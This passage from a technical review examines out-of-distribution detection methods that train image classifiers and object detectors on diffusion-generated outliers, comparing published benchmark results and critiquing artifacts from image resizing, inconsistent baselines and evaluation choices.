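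They measured accuracy on the standard test images and on two harder sets. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that an earlier network misclassified, and ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected version of the test set.

| Extra training pictures | Standard | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.28% | 8.69% | 77.80% |
| Prompts with the class name | 87.74% | 11.18% | 79.20% |
| RandAugment (random distortions of real pictures) | 88.10% | 11.39% | 78.90% |
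| Dream-ID | 88.46% | 12.13% | 80.40% |

Dream-ID had the highest accuracy on all three test sets, but its lead over the best alternative was small. On the standard test it led by 0.36 points, which is also the difference between the two accuracies that Du and colleagues report for training without extra pictures. On ImageNet-V2, where the test has only 1,000 pictures, its lead of 0.7 points amounts to seven pictures. On the harder sets, ordinary prompts also produced most of Dream-ID's gain over no augmentation.

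The amount of noise matters more than $k$, the number of neighbours used to find dense regions. Accuracy on the standard test was 87.62% at a noise setting of 0.005, 88.46% at 0.01 and 87.72% at 0.02, and the gain disappeared at 0.03. Very little noise probably adds little variety, while more noise starts to move samples out of the class. Varying $k$ from 100 to 400 changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points, but at 500 accuracy fell to 87.72%.

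Dream-ID's pictures could also help with outlier detection by serving as ATOL's auxiliary ID examples. Du and colleagues trained on the two kinds of generated picture separately. A classifier trained on both, with Dream-ID pictures labelled as hens and Dream-OOD pictures labelled as outliers, could no longer reject a picture just because Stable Diffusion had made it.

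## Benchmark results and what produces them

Papers on diffusion-generated outliers mostly report results on the same two benchmarks. In both, a ResNet-34 learns to classify images into 100 classes, and the detector has to separate new images of those classes from several sets of OOD images.

Du and colleagues built ImageNet-100 by drawing 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random, which gave 129,860 training images and 5,000 test images. About 40 of the classes are animals, and nearly all the others are manufactured objects. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 pixels wide.

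| Benchmark | OOD set | Contents | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | iNaturalist | 110 classes of plants | 10,000 |
| ImageNet-100 | SUN | Mostly natural scenes | 10,000 |
| ImageNet-100 | Places | Indoor, natural and urban scenes | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | House numbers | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | Scenes | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | Scenes and objects | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | iSUN | Natural scenes | 10,000 |
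| Both | Textures | Surfaces and patterns | 5,640 |

The headline figures are plain averages over the OOD sets, so on ImageNet-100 the Textures set counts for a quarter of the result.

### Average scores from 2023 to 2026

The table gives the published averages. The energy score and ReAct use no outliers. ReAct caps unusually large values in the network's second-to-last layer before computing the energy, so it needs no extra training.

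| Method | Year | ImageNet-100 FPR95 | ImageNet-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 2020 | 48.7% | 89.5% | 80.2% | 77.1% |
| ReAct | 2021 | 41.2% | 91.6% | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| NPOS | 2023 | 44.0% | 89.0% | 46.7% | 85.9% |
| Dream-OOD | 2023 | 38.8% | 92.0% | 40.3% | 90.2% |
| NCIS | 2024 | 33.9% | 93.3% | 10.8% | 97.5% |
| BOOD | 2025 | 35.4% | 92.4% | 10.7% | 97.4% |
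| GOOD | 2025 | 17.7% | 96.3% | 19.5% | 94.7% |
| SBOG | 2026 | 15.3% | 96.9% | 12.4% | 97.2% |
| SBOG, robust encoder | 2026 | 14.8% | 97.0% | 13.0% | 97.0% |

Dream-OOD had the best averages on both benchmarks in 2023, but the best later methods misclassify fewer than half as many outliers on ImageNet-100 and about a quarter as many on CIFAR-100.

SBOG leads on ImageNet-100, while BOOD and NCIS lead on CIFAR-100. BOOD and NCIS differ by 0.2 points there, much less than the standard deviation between training runs, which is 0.8 to 1.0 points for each. Sun and Liu include NCIS in their comparison on ImageNet-100 but leave it out on CIFAR-100, where its average is better than SBOG's.

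Similar averages can also come from very different detectors. The next table gives FPR95 for each CIFAR-100 test set:

| Method | SVHN | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 84.9% | 82.1% | 81.8% | 73.6% | 78.7% |
| Dream-OOD | 58.8% | 70.9% | 24.3% | 1.1% | 46.6% |
| NCIS | 14.4% | 8.7% | 21.7% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| BOOD | 5.4% | 40.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 5.1% |
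| GOOD | 6.7% | 54.9% | 6.1% | 0.1% | 29.8% |
| SBOG | 5.4% | 47.5% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 5.7% |

BOOD accepts more than four times as many Places365 pictures as NCIS, and NCIS accepts about ten times as many LSUN pictures as BOOD. Replacing one of the five test sets could therefore easily change the ranking.

### Dream-OOD against the methods of its time

On ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD's average FPR95 was 2.4 points better than ReAct's. Its AUROC was 0.4 points better, equal to the standard deviation over its three runs. ReAct was slightly better on iNaturalist. These gains are small given that generating 100,000 pictures roughly tripled the total computing time. On CIFAR-100, the difference in FPR95 was much larger, at 37 points.

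On Places, Du and colleagues' method improved FPR95 by 5.2 points over the strongest competitor, ReAct, which had 45.1%. They highlight an improvement of 19.8 points over NPOS, which they call the best baseline, but NPOS had an FPR95 of 59.7% there, worse than both ReAct and VOS (47.6%).

Textures is the set where Dream-OOD does worst:

| Method | iNaturalist | Places | SUN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
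| Energy score | 32.5% | 50.8% | 47.6% | 63.8% |
| ReAct | 22.4% | 45.1% | 37.9% | 59.3% |
| k-NN distance | 28.7% | 65.8% | 58.1% | 12.9% |
| NPOS | 53.8% | 59.7% | 53.5% | 9.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 24.1% | 39.9% | 36.9% | 54.0% |
| NCIS | 20.7% | 34.6% | 35.4% | 44.8% |
| BOOD | 18.3% | 33.3% | 37.9% | 51.9% |
| GOOD | 9.2% | 24.8% | 17.2% | 19.5% |
| SBOG | 9.4% | 14.4% | 13.2% | 24.3% |

Dream-OOD mistakes texture images for in-distribution data six times as often as NPOS, which trains on feature vectors. Gao and colleagues suggest that textures are easy to recognise in feature space but that Stable Diffusion has trouble generating images with similar features.

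The k-NN result suggests that the energy score is another cause. The k-NN detector scores each test picture by its distance from the training pictures in an ordinary classifier's feature space. It is trained without outliers, yet it accepts only 12.9% of textures. The classifier's features therefore already contain the information needed to reject textures, and the energy score misses most of it. Dream-OOD's detector computes its score from the energy alone, so it would probably have had trouble with textures even with better outliers.

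### Generated outliers against real ones

On CIFAR-100, Dream-OOD did better than 300,000 real outliers on FPR95 (40.3% against 54.3%) but not on AUROC (90.2% against 91.3%). The results differ because FPR95 counts how many outliers pass the threshold, while AUROC also depends on how high their scores are. At the FPR95 threshold, every rejected outlier scores lower than at least 95% of ID pictures. The published averages therefore imply that an outlier accepted by the Dream-OOD detector scores higher than 17% to 24% of ID pictures on average, compared with 12% to 16% for the detector trained on real outliers. Because the outliers that Dream-OOD accepts are fewer but score higher relative to ID pictures, an operator willing to reject more than 5% of ID pictures might do better with the detector trained on real outliers.

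Training on real outliers can probably achieve a lower FPR95 than 54.3%. In the POEM experiments of Ming and colleagues, a CIFAR-100 classifier trained on randomly chosen real outliers had an average FPR95 of 19.3%. The training setup and the outlier collection were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the gap is large enough that Dream-OOD's advantage may depend on how Du and colleagues used the real outliers.

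### Traces of resizing

Stable Diffusion 1.4 normally generates images 512 pixels wide, which must be shrunk to 32 pixels before a CIFAR-100 classifier can train on them. Doorenbos and colleagues tested different ways of shrinking them, using Dream-OOD's embeddings with its nearest-neighbour sampler and training on 6,400 outliers. Changing only the interpolation method lowered average FPR95 from 48.8% to 33.5%.

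The two methods were nearest-neighbour and bilinear interpolation. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which is unrelated to the nearest-neighbour sampler, copies one original pixel for each new pixel. Bilinear interpolation blends adjacent pixels. For example, a program might shrink a row of six pixels with brightness 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90 to three pixels. Copying the first pixel of each pair gives 10, 10, 90, which keeps the sharp edge. Averaging each pair gives 10, 50, 90, which softens it.

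A detector can learn this difference as follows:

1. The program shrinks every generated outlier with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which leaves unusually sharp and jagged edges.
2. The CIFAR-100 training pictures have softer edges, so the network can reduce the separation loss by giving jagged pictures a low score.
3. At test time, the evaluation code shrinks the real outliers with a different method. Their edges are soft, and the detector accepts many of them.

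Doorenbos and colleagues saw large drops in performance that seemed to occur when the training and testing methods didn't match. They conclude that OOD detectors respond more to low-level image statistics than to meaning. To address this, they choose between the two methods at random during training. With full NCIS, this lowered FPR95 further, from 18.6% to 12.8%.

Over the component tests, the result falls 36 points, from 48.8% to 12.8%. Changes in resizing account for 21.1 points, the new embeddings for 9.3 and the two sampler changes for 5.6. Testing the changes in another order might divide the improvement differently, but in this sequence resizing contributed more than all the changes to how the outliers were chosen combined.

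Gao and colleagues also found that GOOD had a lower average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 with a 128-pixel generator (19.5%) than with a 512-pixel one (25.7%), although the larger generator was better on textures. They think the smaller model is better suited to low-resolution pictures and that its images lose less information when resized.

### Could matching traces inflate the scores?

Even if training and testing use the same shrinking method, a detector could get a good score by recognising the traces that method leaves. CIFAR-100 pictures are already 32 pixels wide, so the code doesn't shrink them, whereas photographs of textures and scenes start out larger. If the same function shrinks the generated outliers and the test outliers, its traces appear in both but not in the ID pictures.

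Several results fit this explanation. The improvements are much larger on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet-100, where ID pictures and outliers are all large photographs that need similar resizing. Compared with the plain energy score, BOOD lowered FPR95 by 69.5 points on CIFAR-100 but by only 13.3 on ImageNet-100, and NCIS lowered it by 69.4 and 14.8 points. The simple alternatives to Dream-OOD, such as prompting with other class names, also helped a great deal on CIFAR-100 and little or not at all on ImageNet-100. However, the CIFAR-100 baseline was also much weaker, which left more room for improvement.

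The Places365 results are also suspicious, because the dataset shares categories with CIFAR-100. Both have categories for *forest*, *mountain*, *bridge*, *castle* and *skyscraper*, although Du and colleagues describe the categories of every OOD set as disjoint from the ID classes. Doorenbos and colleagues describe the test set as a random sample of 10,000 Places365 pictures, so some of them probably show known classes. A detector that relied only on content should accept those pictures. NCIS rejects more than 91% of the set, which is easier to explain if its detector also responds to how the pictures were processed.

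Traces of resizing can't be the whole explanation. SVHN's house-number images are already 32 pixels wide, yet BOOD lowered FPR95 on them from 84.9% to 5.4%. A control experiment in *BOOD* decoded training embeddings without moving them across a boundary. Those images came from the same generator as BOOD's actual outliers and should carry the same traces, but the detector trained on them did far worse than chance. The content of the outliers must therefore matter a lot.

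A more direct test would be to enlarge the CIFAR-100 test images, shrink them again with the evaluation code, and check whether the detector starts to reject them. This would barely change their content, so a large increase in rejections would show that the detector had learned to detect resizing. Passing ID images through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder would similarly test whether it had learned to recognise generated images instead of unfamiliar ones.

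### GOOD's test-time score

GOOD's average FPR95 on ImageNet-100 is 17.7% with its own test-time score but 30.8% with the ordinary energy score, so 13.1 points of its improvement come from the new score.

With the energy score, GOOD's lead over NCIS shrinks from 16.2 points to 3.1, and its AUROC of 92.8% is slightly below NCIS's 93.3%. This is the fairer comparison for judging the generated images, because the NCIS detector also computes its score from the energy alone.

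The combined score is a weighted average of the k-NN distance $D$ and the energy $\hat{E}$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$G(x) = w\,D(x) + (1-w)\,\hat{E}(x), \qquad w = 1 - e^{-a\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{test}}\,\Vert\,q_{\text{ID}})}.$$

Here $q_{\text{test}}$ and $q_{\text{ID}}$ are the distributions of k-NN distances in the test set and in a separate set of ID pictures, and $a$ is a positive constant. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the test set has unusual k-NN distances, the score relies more on them. This suits the benchmark because the k-NN distance is much better on textures and the energy is better on scenes.

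The difficulty is that $w$ depends on the whole test set. In a made-up example, call a k-NN distance "long" if only 5% of ID pictures exceed it, and suppose that 90% of texture pictures do. With $a = 1$, the weight depends on how many of the test pictures are textures:

| Share of textures in the test set | KL | Weight $w$ of the k-NN distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.38 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.53 |
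| 1% | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

When outliers are rare, as they often are in practice, the score depends almost entirely on the energy, and the detector again fails to detect textures. A larger $a$ would raise the weight but also make it more sensitive to chance variation in the ID pictures. A system that scores pictures one at a time has no test set from which to calculate $w$.

Gao and colleagues describe the calculation in two ways. In the main text, they compare the test set with ID pictures, but in the appendix they compare the scores of ID pictures with those of the OOD set. The second version would require knowing which pictures are outliers, which is what the detector is supposed to determine.

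The published figures show how much it helps to know which kind of outlier to expect. If an ordinary classifier uses whichever of the energy and the k-NN distance works better on each ImageNet-100 test set, its average FPR95 is 35.0%, about the same as BOOD's. Adding ReAct as a third choice lowers it to 29.6%, which is better than NCIS. Neither result uses training outliers, but both require knowing the kind of outlier in advance to choose the right score.

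Part of GOOD's improvement might remain if the weight were fixed in advance, for example by using the generated outliers to choose it. The component tests don't include that run, or one that applies the combined score to the original classifier.

### Differences between the papers

The papers also train their detectors differently, so the remaining differences are hard to attribute to the outliers. The table gives the training settings for ImageNet-100.

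| Method | Stable Diffusion | Outliers | Detector training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD | 1.4 | 100,000 | 100 epochs, learning rate 0.1 |
| NCIS | 1.4 | – | 20 epochs, learning rate 0.001 |
| BOOD | 1.4 | 100,000 | Learning rate 0.1 |
| GOOD | 1.5 | 23,000 | 50 epochs, learning rate 0.0001 |
| SBOG | 1.5 | Up to 1,000,000 | – |

Doorenbos and colleagues attribute their improvement over Dream-OOD to better outliers, because "training hyperparameters were kept unchanged". But they list a different number of epochs from Du and colleagues on both benchmarks, a different learning rate on ImageNet-100 and a different outlier weight on CIFAR-100. The released Dream-OOD code may use different settings from the paper. NCIS also seems to have started from a trained classifier, as GOOD does, because it reached 87.2% accuracy after only 20 epochs at such a low learning rate.

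The choice of network can matter more than the choice of outliers. With NCIS outliers, replacing the ResNet-34 with ConvNeXt, a larger and more modern network, lowered average FPR95 on ImageNet-100 from 34.9% to 22.2%. This 12.7-point drop is much larger than the 4.9-point difference between Dream-OOD and NCIS. On textures, FPR95 fell from 48.5% to 18.1%. Doorenbos and colleagues don't report how ConvNeXt performs without the outliers, so the network itself may account for much of the improvement.

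SBOG is even harder to compare. Sun and Liu list the settings of its sampler in detail but give no test-time score or training schedule for the image detector. They say they follow the protocol of earlier work, but that work includes both Dream-OOD, whose score depends only on the energy, and GOOD, whose score adds the k-NN distance. They describe a ResNet-34 trained with ordinary classification loss and say the generated pictures serve as outliers "during detector calibration". That wording suggests a separate stage after ordinary training, but it doesn't show which score they used.

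Part of SBOG's lead may also come from its larger set of outliers, since NCIS improved steadily with more outliers. SBOG's sampler collects up to 10,000 embeddings per class and generates one picture from each, for a total of up to a million pictures, ten times as many as Dream-OOD. At the speed Du and colleagues reported, generating them would take about 100 hours. Sun and Liu don't report ID accuracy in their comparison tables, so it is unclear whether the better detection came with lower classification accuracy.

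The two papers also start from different baselines. For CIFAR-100 without outliers, GOOD reports an average FPR95 of 48.3%, while Dream-OOD reports 80.2% for the energy score with the same type of network. Dream-OOD therefore improved more on its baseline, by 39.9 points against 28.8, although GOOD's final FPR95 was much lower. The two baselines may use different scores or different training. The test pictures may differ too, because GOOD labels one set "LSUN-R", a resized version of LSUN, where Dream-OOD writes only "LSUN". GOOD's baseline row also contains a small error. It gives the same AUROC for house numbers and Places365, and the five values average 85.5% instead of the stated 84.2%.

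Dream-OOD's averages of 38.8% and 40.3% are identical to two decimal places in all the later comparisons because they come from a single set of experiments, so their repetition isn't evidence of replication. The closest thing to a replication is the component test for NCIS, in which Doorenbos and colleagues rebuilt Dream-OOD's embeddings and sampler. With only 6,400 outliers, they got an FPR95 of 48.8% or 33.5% on CIFAR-100, depending on the resizing. This supports the claim that Dream-OOD's outliers help on CIFAR-100, but it can't confirm the exact figure.

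Sun and Liu note that BOOD and GOOD had no public official code at the time, so they copied those results as well. Comparing the methods using the same network, training schedule, score and number of outliers would give a much more reliable ranking.

### What "only ID data" leaves out

Du and colleagues describe Dream-OOD as "provided with only the in-distribution (ID) data and classes". The user doesn't have to collect anything else, but Dream-OOD relies on Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION-5B, a set of 5 billion captioned pictures scraped from the web. Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, which was also trained on a very large number of captioned pictures.

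The comparison between Dream-OOD and ReAct or the k-NN distance is uneven, because the latter two use only what a ResNet-34 learned from the ID images. Dream-OOD's detector also learns from images generated by Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a wide range of plants, scenes and textures. Some of the benchmark photographs may have been in Stable Diffusion's training data, since they also circulate on the web. That could make the generated outliers more like the test outliers than they would be in a specialised field, though it wouldn't give the detector the test outliers' labels.

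A large pretrained model, if available, can also serve as the detector. NPOS with a ResNet-34 has an average FPR95 of 44.0% on ImageNet-100, but in earlier experiments Tao and colleagues reached 5.8% by using the same sampler with a fine-tuned CLIP model. That is far below SBOG's 14.8%, and it required no generated images. The two experiments may have used different lists of 100 classes, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

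CLIP-based detectors also do well with more classes, and generated outliers can still help them. On the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, SynOOD's edited images lowered one such detector's FPR95 from 25.4% to 14.3%.

Despite these comparisons, a small detector is still useful. A ResNet-34 needs much less memory and computation than a large vision model, and training on generated outliers can give it some of the larger model's knowledge. But if the finished system can run CLIP, the relevant baselines include a CLIP-based detector as well as other detectors built on a ResNet-34.

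### Outliers that resemble the known classes

Most of the benchmark outliers are far-OOD. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* criticises the field for concentrating on far-OOD tests and argues that near-OOD inputs are more likely to cause serious failures because their features resemble those of known classes. For example, an animal classifier is more likely to misidentify an unfamiliar breed than industrial equipment.

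The ImageNet-100 classes include *leopard*, *lion* and *tiger*, but none of the benchmark's four OOD sets is a collection of animals, so a detector can get an excellent score without having to distinguish a leopard from a jaguar. The 900 ImageNet classes that Du and colleagues left out would make a convenient near-OOD test, since they include *jaguar*, *cheetah* and *snow leopard*. Because all the pictures come from the same collection, the detector would also have fewer processing differences to exploit. Methods that use those class names to make outliers, such as SONA, would need a different test.

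Near-OOD detection appears considerably harder than far-OOD detection in SONA's results. On ImageNet-200, its AUROC was 88.4% for near-OOD images and 95.9% for far-OOD images, even though its edits are designed to help with near-OOD images. In one of SONA's component tests, a change that improved far-OOD detection made near-OOD detection worse.

OpenOOD v1.5 is a benchmark suite that reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, and NINCO is a set of images that people checked individually to make sure they contain no ImageNet class. The main comparison tables for Dream-OOD, NCIS, BOOD, GOOD and SBOG use neither, so they don't show which of these methods is best at rejecting images that resemble the training classes.

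## Generated outliers in object detection and specialised images

An image classifier assigns one label to a whole picture, while an object detector has to draw a box around each object in a scene and label it. A street photograph might show cars and pedestrians, which the detector was trained to recognise, and a sofa in the road, which it was not. The detector therefore has to classify each box separately as known or unknown.

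The detector can fail on the sofa in two ways. It may draw a box around the sofa and label it a car, the same kind of error a classifier makes. Or it may draw no box at all. Annotators usually draw boxes only around the known classes, and training treats everything outside those boxes as background. If a sofa appears in a training picture without a box, the detector learns to ignore it. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that when the detector misses an object this way, the rest of a driving system has nothing to act on and no sign of the miss.

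Most OOD methods for detectors, including VOS, score boxes that the detector has already drawn. VOS feeds its outlier vectors into the classification layer, so they affect how the detector classifies a box but not where it draws one. Generated images pass through the whole detector, so in principle they can also train it to find unfamiliar objects.

### Dream-Box: replacing the objects inside the boxes

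Isaac-Medina and Breckon (2025), in *Dream-Box*, adapted Dream-OOD's idea to object detection. Their ID data is PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with boxes around objects of 20 everyday classes. They make outliers as follows:

1. Pick a training picture and use its first box as a mask.
2. Fill the mask with a strange object, using a version of Stable Diffusion 2 made for inpainting.
3. Repeat with the next box in the edited picture until every box has a new object, and label the new objects as outliers.

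They sampled 5,000 pictures and skipped boxes with an area below 2,000 pixels, because Stable Diffusion sometimes erased small objects instead of replacing them.

They tried two kinds of prompt. The first inserts the class name into 20 descriptions of impossible things, such as a bus that is melting and re-forming at once. The second adds Gaussian noise to the CLIP embedding of the class name. Because the second doesn't use an image encoder or search for sparse regions, it resembles the Gaussian-noise baseline in the Dream-OOD paper more than Dream-OOD itself.

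The detector is Faster R-CNN. One network proposes regions that may contain an object, and two other parts classify the object and adjust its box. Isaac-Medina and Breckon train the proposal network to treat the outliers as objects, but they leave the outliers out of the other two parts' training to protect performance on the known classes. A separation loss like Dream-OOD's pushes the energies of known objects and outliers apart. They decided against adding an "unknown" class, because real outliers may look quite different from the generated ones.

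The test outliers come from 930 photographs in another dataset, COCO, that contain none of the 20 classes. FFS (Feature Flow Synthesis), a successor to VOS, also generates feature vectors.

| Method | Training outliers | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | None | 71.0% | 83.5% |
| Energy score | None | 56.9% | 83.7% |
| Dream-Box, noisy embeddings | Pictures | 65.0% | 79.3% |
| Dream-Box, text prompts | Pictures | 59.4% | 80.4% |
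| VOS | Feature vectors | 47.8% | 89.0% |
| FFS | Feature vectors | 44.2% | 89.7% |

The plain energy score, which uses no outliers, beats both versions of Dream-Box on both measures, so Isaac-Medina and Breckon are generous in describing their results as comparable to those of traditional methods. The VOS figures are for a different network, but *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* lists an FPR95 of 47.5% for VOS with a ResNet-50, the network Dream-Box uses. The generated pictures therefore don't seem to have improved detection here.

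The generated images do help to explain the poor result. Even at the best noise setting, one dog disappears and leaves an empty box, a bus still looks like a bus, and a bottle becomes unrecognisable. Training on the empty box teaches the proposal network that background is an object, and training on the bus teaches the detector to reject buses. Nobody could have seen these mistakes in feature vectors, but Isaac-Medina and Breckon didn't count the failures or remove them from the training data.

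The test may also miss part of the benefit. Ilyas and colleagues note that methods which score existing boxes do not evaluate whether the detector finds unknown objects. If training the proposal network on outliers made it find more unknown objects, FPR95 and AUROC would not show it.

### SynOE-OD: checking each outlier and adding a class

Ilyas and colleagues' method, SynOE-OD, does add a class for unknown objects. Its main training data is NuImages, a set of street photographs taken from cars, with seven known classes such as *car*, *pedestrian* and *bicycle*. The pipeline has five steps:

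1. Ask ChatGPT for objects that are unusual in a street scene. The resulting list has 90 entries. About two thirds are animals, and most of the rest are household items and road debris.
2. Choose a known object or a free stretch of road, cut out the area around it, and have Stable Diffusion inpaint a random item from the list. Paste the result back into the picture.
3. Use Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, to draw a tight box around the new item.
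4. If the known object has reappeared instead, restore the original pixels and label. If Grounding DINO finds nothing, discard the box.
5. Fine-tune an ordinary detector on the pictures, with one extra class for all the outliers.

The resulting dataset has 10,702 images containing 82,197 known objects and 15,604 outliers. The program can draw the bounding boxes automatically because it has the instructions given to Stable Diffusion, whereas a car on the road has no such information about the next obstacle.

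Step 4 also counts how often a supposed outlier still shows a known class, which the classification papers do not. Of 9,952 cars that the program tried to replace, 1,307 (about 13%) were still cars afterwards. The true number may be higher, since Grounding DINO can also make mistakes. Restoring these cars raised the detector's average precision on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

Average precision (AP) summarises how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are correct, over all confidence thresholds. A box is correct only if its overlap with the true box (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) is large enough. The AP figures here are averages over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%.

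This makes the tight boxes essential. Suppose a penguin replaces a car but fills only 40% of the car's old box. If a detector learns to draw boxes of the old size, its box will have only a 40% overlap with the penguin's, which counts as both a miss and a false alarm. AP on RoadObstacle, a test set of obstacles on roads, was 1.3% when Ilyas and colleagues trained on the original boxes and 46.9% when they trained on the refined ones.

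### Results on real street scenes

OoDIS is a benchmark that tests whether a detector finds individual unknown objects in street scenes. The strongest entry before SynOE-OD was Grounding DINO, which used a set of general prompts and no outlier training. The table gives AP, with SynOE-OD trained on NuImages and a second street dataset, Cityscapes.

| Detector | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
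|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, prompts only | 48.5% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Grounding DINO with SynOE-OD | 55.6% | 29.4% | 39.2% |
| DINO-DETR (ResNet-50) with SynOE-OD | 48.8% | 26.9% | 35.3% |
| DINO-DETR (Swin-L) with SynOE-OD | 57.6% | 25.7% | 35.9% |

The paper's main figures use the best-scoring detector for each test set, but Grounding DINO alone improves by about 7 points on two sets and 16.5 on the third. DINO-DETR doesn't accept text and originally detected only a fixed list of classes, yet after fine-tuning it matches or beats the prompted detector. Some of DINO-DETR's ability comes from Grounding DINO, which drew the boxes it was trained on.

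RoadAnomaly is still difficult. Its images come from the web and include unusual viewpoints and dense groups such as flocks of sheep, whereas each training image contains at most three outliers.

Outlier detection depends heavily on finding the objects, as a comparison with VOS on RoadObstacle shows. The dataset contains 557 objects. VOS, retrained on the original NuImages pictures, found 16 of them. A detector trained only on ID data found 142 when every box it drew was counted as an outlier. SynOE-OD found 474, but with 471 false alarms.

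Ilyas and colleagues also measured the background effect by leaving 2,741 of the generated outliers in the training pictures without boxes. AP on RoadAnomaly dropped by 6.0 points for DINO-DETR and by 9.2 points for Grounding DINO, to about 20% for both. The unlabelled objects thus undid part of the training on the labelled ones.

### How many outliers, and of what kinds

Ilyas and colleagues tested how many outliers the method needs by keeping the number of pictures fixed and varying the share of edited ones. LostAndFound is another test set of real road hazards. The second column gives AP on the known classes.

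| Outliers used | Known classes | LostAndFound | RoadAnomaly | RoadObstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 12.0% |
| 25% | 40.0% | 29.9% | 26.1% | 46.4% |
| 50% | 39.9% | 30.4% | 26.2% | 48.2% |
| 70% | 39.2% | 31.0% | 25.5% | 48.1% |
| 100% | 38.7% | 32.2% | 26.0% | 48.7% |

On every test set, training on a quarter of the outliers gives at least 91% of the improvement from using all of them, and it lowers performance on the known classes by only 0.4 points. A smaller share might be enough, since 25% was the smallest tested.

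With the full set, AP fell by 3.5 points for bicycles and 3.2 for trailers, two rare classes that the program often replaced. It fell by only 0.7 points for buses, which are also rare but which the program never replaced. Replacing only common objects, such as cars, would probably avoid much of the loss.

The vocabulary raises a different concern. ChatGPT proposed it without reference to the test sets, but 20 of its 90 classes also occur in them, and entries such as *bloated plastic bag* and three kinds of pylon suit a test of road debris very well. Ilyas and colleagues therefore removed those 20 classes and trained again. As a control, they instead removed 20 classes that appear in none of the test sets. These are the results for DINO-DETR with a ResNet-50:

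| Classes removed | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 26.0% | 32.0% |
| 20 that occur in the test sets | 47.2% | 25.8% | 30.5% |
| 20 that don't | 48.3% | 25.9% | 31.5% |

Including the test classes in training improved results by about one point on RoadObstacle and LostAndFound. With Grounding DINO, AP on LostAndFound fell from 29.2% to 25.6% without the test classes, but it fell slightly further, to 25.1%, in the control. This drop therefore seems to come from reduced variety.

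This is good evidence that the detector doesn't just memorise a list of names, but weaker evidence about completely new kinds of object. Eleven of the removed classes are animals, and about fifty other animals stay in the vocabulary, so a detector that has never seen a removed species in the road has still seen many similar ones.

SynOE-OD does far better against its baselines than Dream-Box does against its own, but the two methods use different detectors, data and measures. One plausible reason for the gap is that SynOE-OD checks each generated object, which removes empty boxes and surviving known objects like those visible in Dream-Box's pictures.

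### Images that Stable Diffusion cannot draw well

Stable Diffusion's training data contains many street scenes and household objects but far fewer retinal scans and close-ups of machine parts. Doorenbos and colleagues name this as a limitation of NCIS, because its frozen, general-purpose image decoder restricts how realistic its outliers can be in fields such as medical imaging.

Choosing a better embedding can't remove this limit, because every embedding still decodes into an image that Stable Diffusion can generate. If none of these images looks like a real retinal scan, the classifier can detect the outliers by their texture and colour without learning anything about eye disease.

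*RODEO* (2025) reports a similar problem with DreamBooth, a technique for adapting a text-to-image model to example pictures. DreamBooth with Stable Diffusion produced outliers very far from the ID data. The paper suggests that Stable Diffusion is biased towards the natural images and portraits that dominate training sets such as LAION.

### A feature-space method on four specialised datasets

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, whose method is called GCOS, avoids the problem by generating feature vectors:

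1. For each class, find the directions in feature space along which the training features vary least.
2. Start at the average feature vector of the class and move along one of these directions.
3. Stop at a random point where the distance from the class, measured relative to its normal spread, lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles for held-out ID images.
4. Train the network to separate the energies of these points from those of real features.

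The percentiles keep the outliers from being too easy to detect or too similar to the data, although up to one in twenty real images lies equally far out.

The paper tests near-OOD detection on four datasets:

| Dataset | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digits, each in its own colour | Digits in other colours |
| Stanford Dogs | 10 breeds | 5 similar breeds |
| MVTec | 7 kinds of industrial object without defects | The same objects with defects |
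| Retinopathy | Retinal photographs with 5 grades of diabetic disease | Other eye diseases |

In Colored MNIST and MVTec, the outliers still belong to the known classes, so the detector has to identify an unusual colour or a defect instead of a new kind of object. The paper's results for Dream-OOD and NCIS use settings tuned for each dataset. Each cell below gives AUROC, then FPR95.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Dogs | MVTec | Retinopathy |
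|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 85.6 / 32.5 | 88.4 / 80.0 | 94.9 / 27.7 | 69.7 / 81.5 |
| VOS | 94.7 / 18.5 | 99.3 / 5.0 | 80.4 / 70.8 | 70.5 / 80.0 |
| Dream-OOD | 96.0 / 25.5 | 79.0 / 80.0 | 94.7 / 27.7 | 73.4 / 89.0 |
| NCIS | 96.7 / 24.5 | 99.4 / 10.0 | 96.5 / 3.1 | 75.3 / 85.5 |
| GCOS | 99.5 / 1.0 | 99.6 / 0.0 | 95.6 / 23.1 | 79.2 / 73.0 |

GCOS has the highest average AUROC, 93.5%, against 92.0% for NCIS and 85.8% for Dream-OOD. But the paper also reports averages over five training runs of GCOS, in which AUROC drops to 92.9% on Colored MNIST, 97.4% on dogs and 76.6% on retinal images, and rises to 98.7% on MVTec. The overall average is then 91.4%, slightly below that of NCIS. FPR95 on dogs rises from 0% to 24%. The paper doesn't give five-run averages for NCIS, so neither method has a clear lead.

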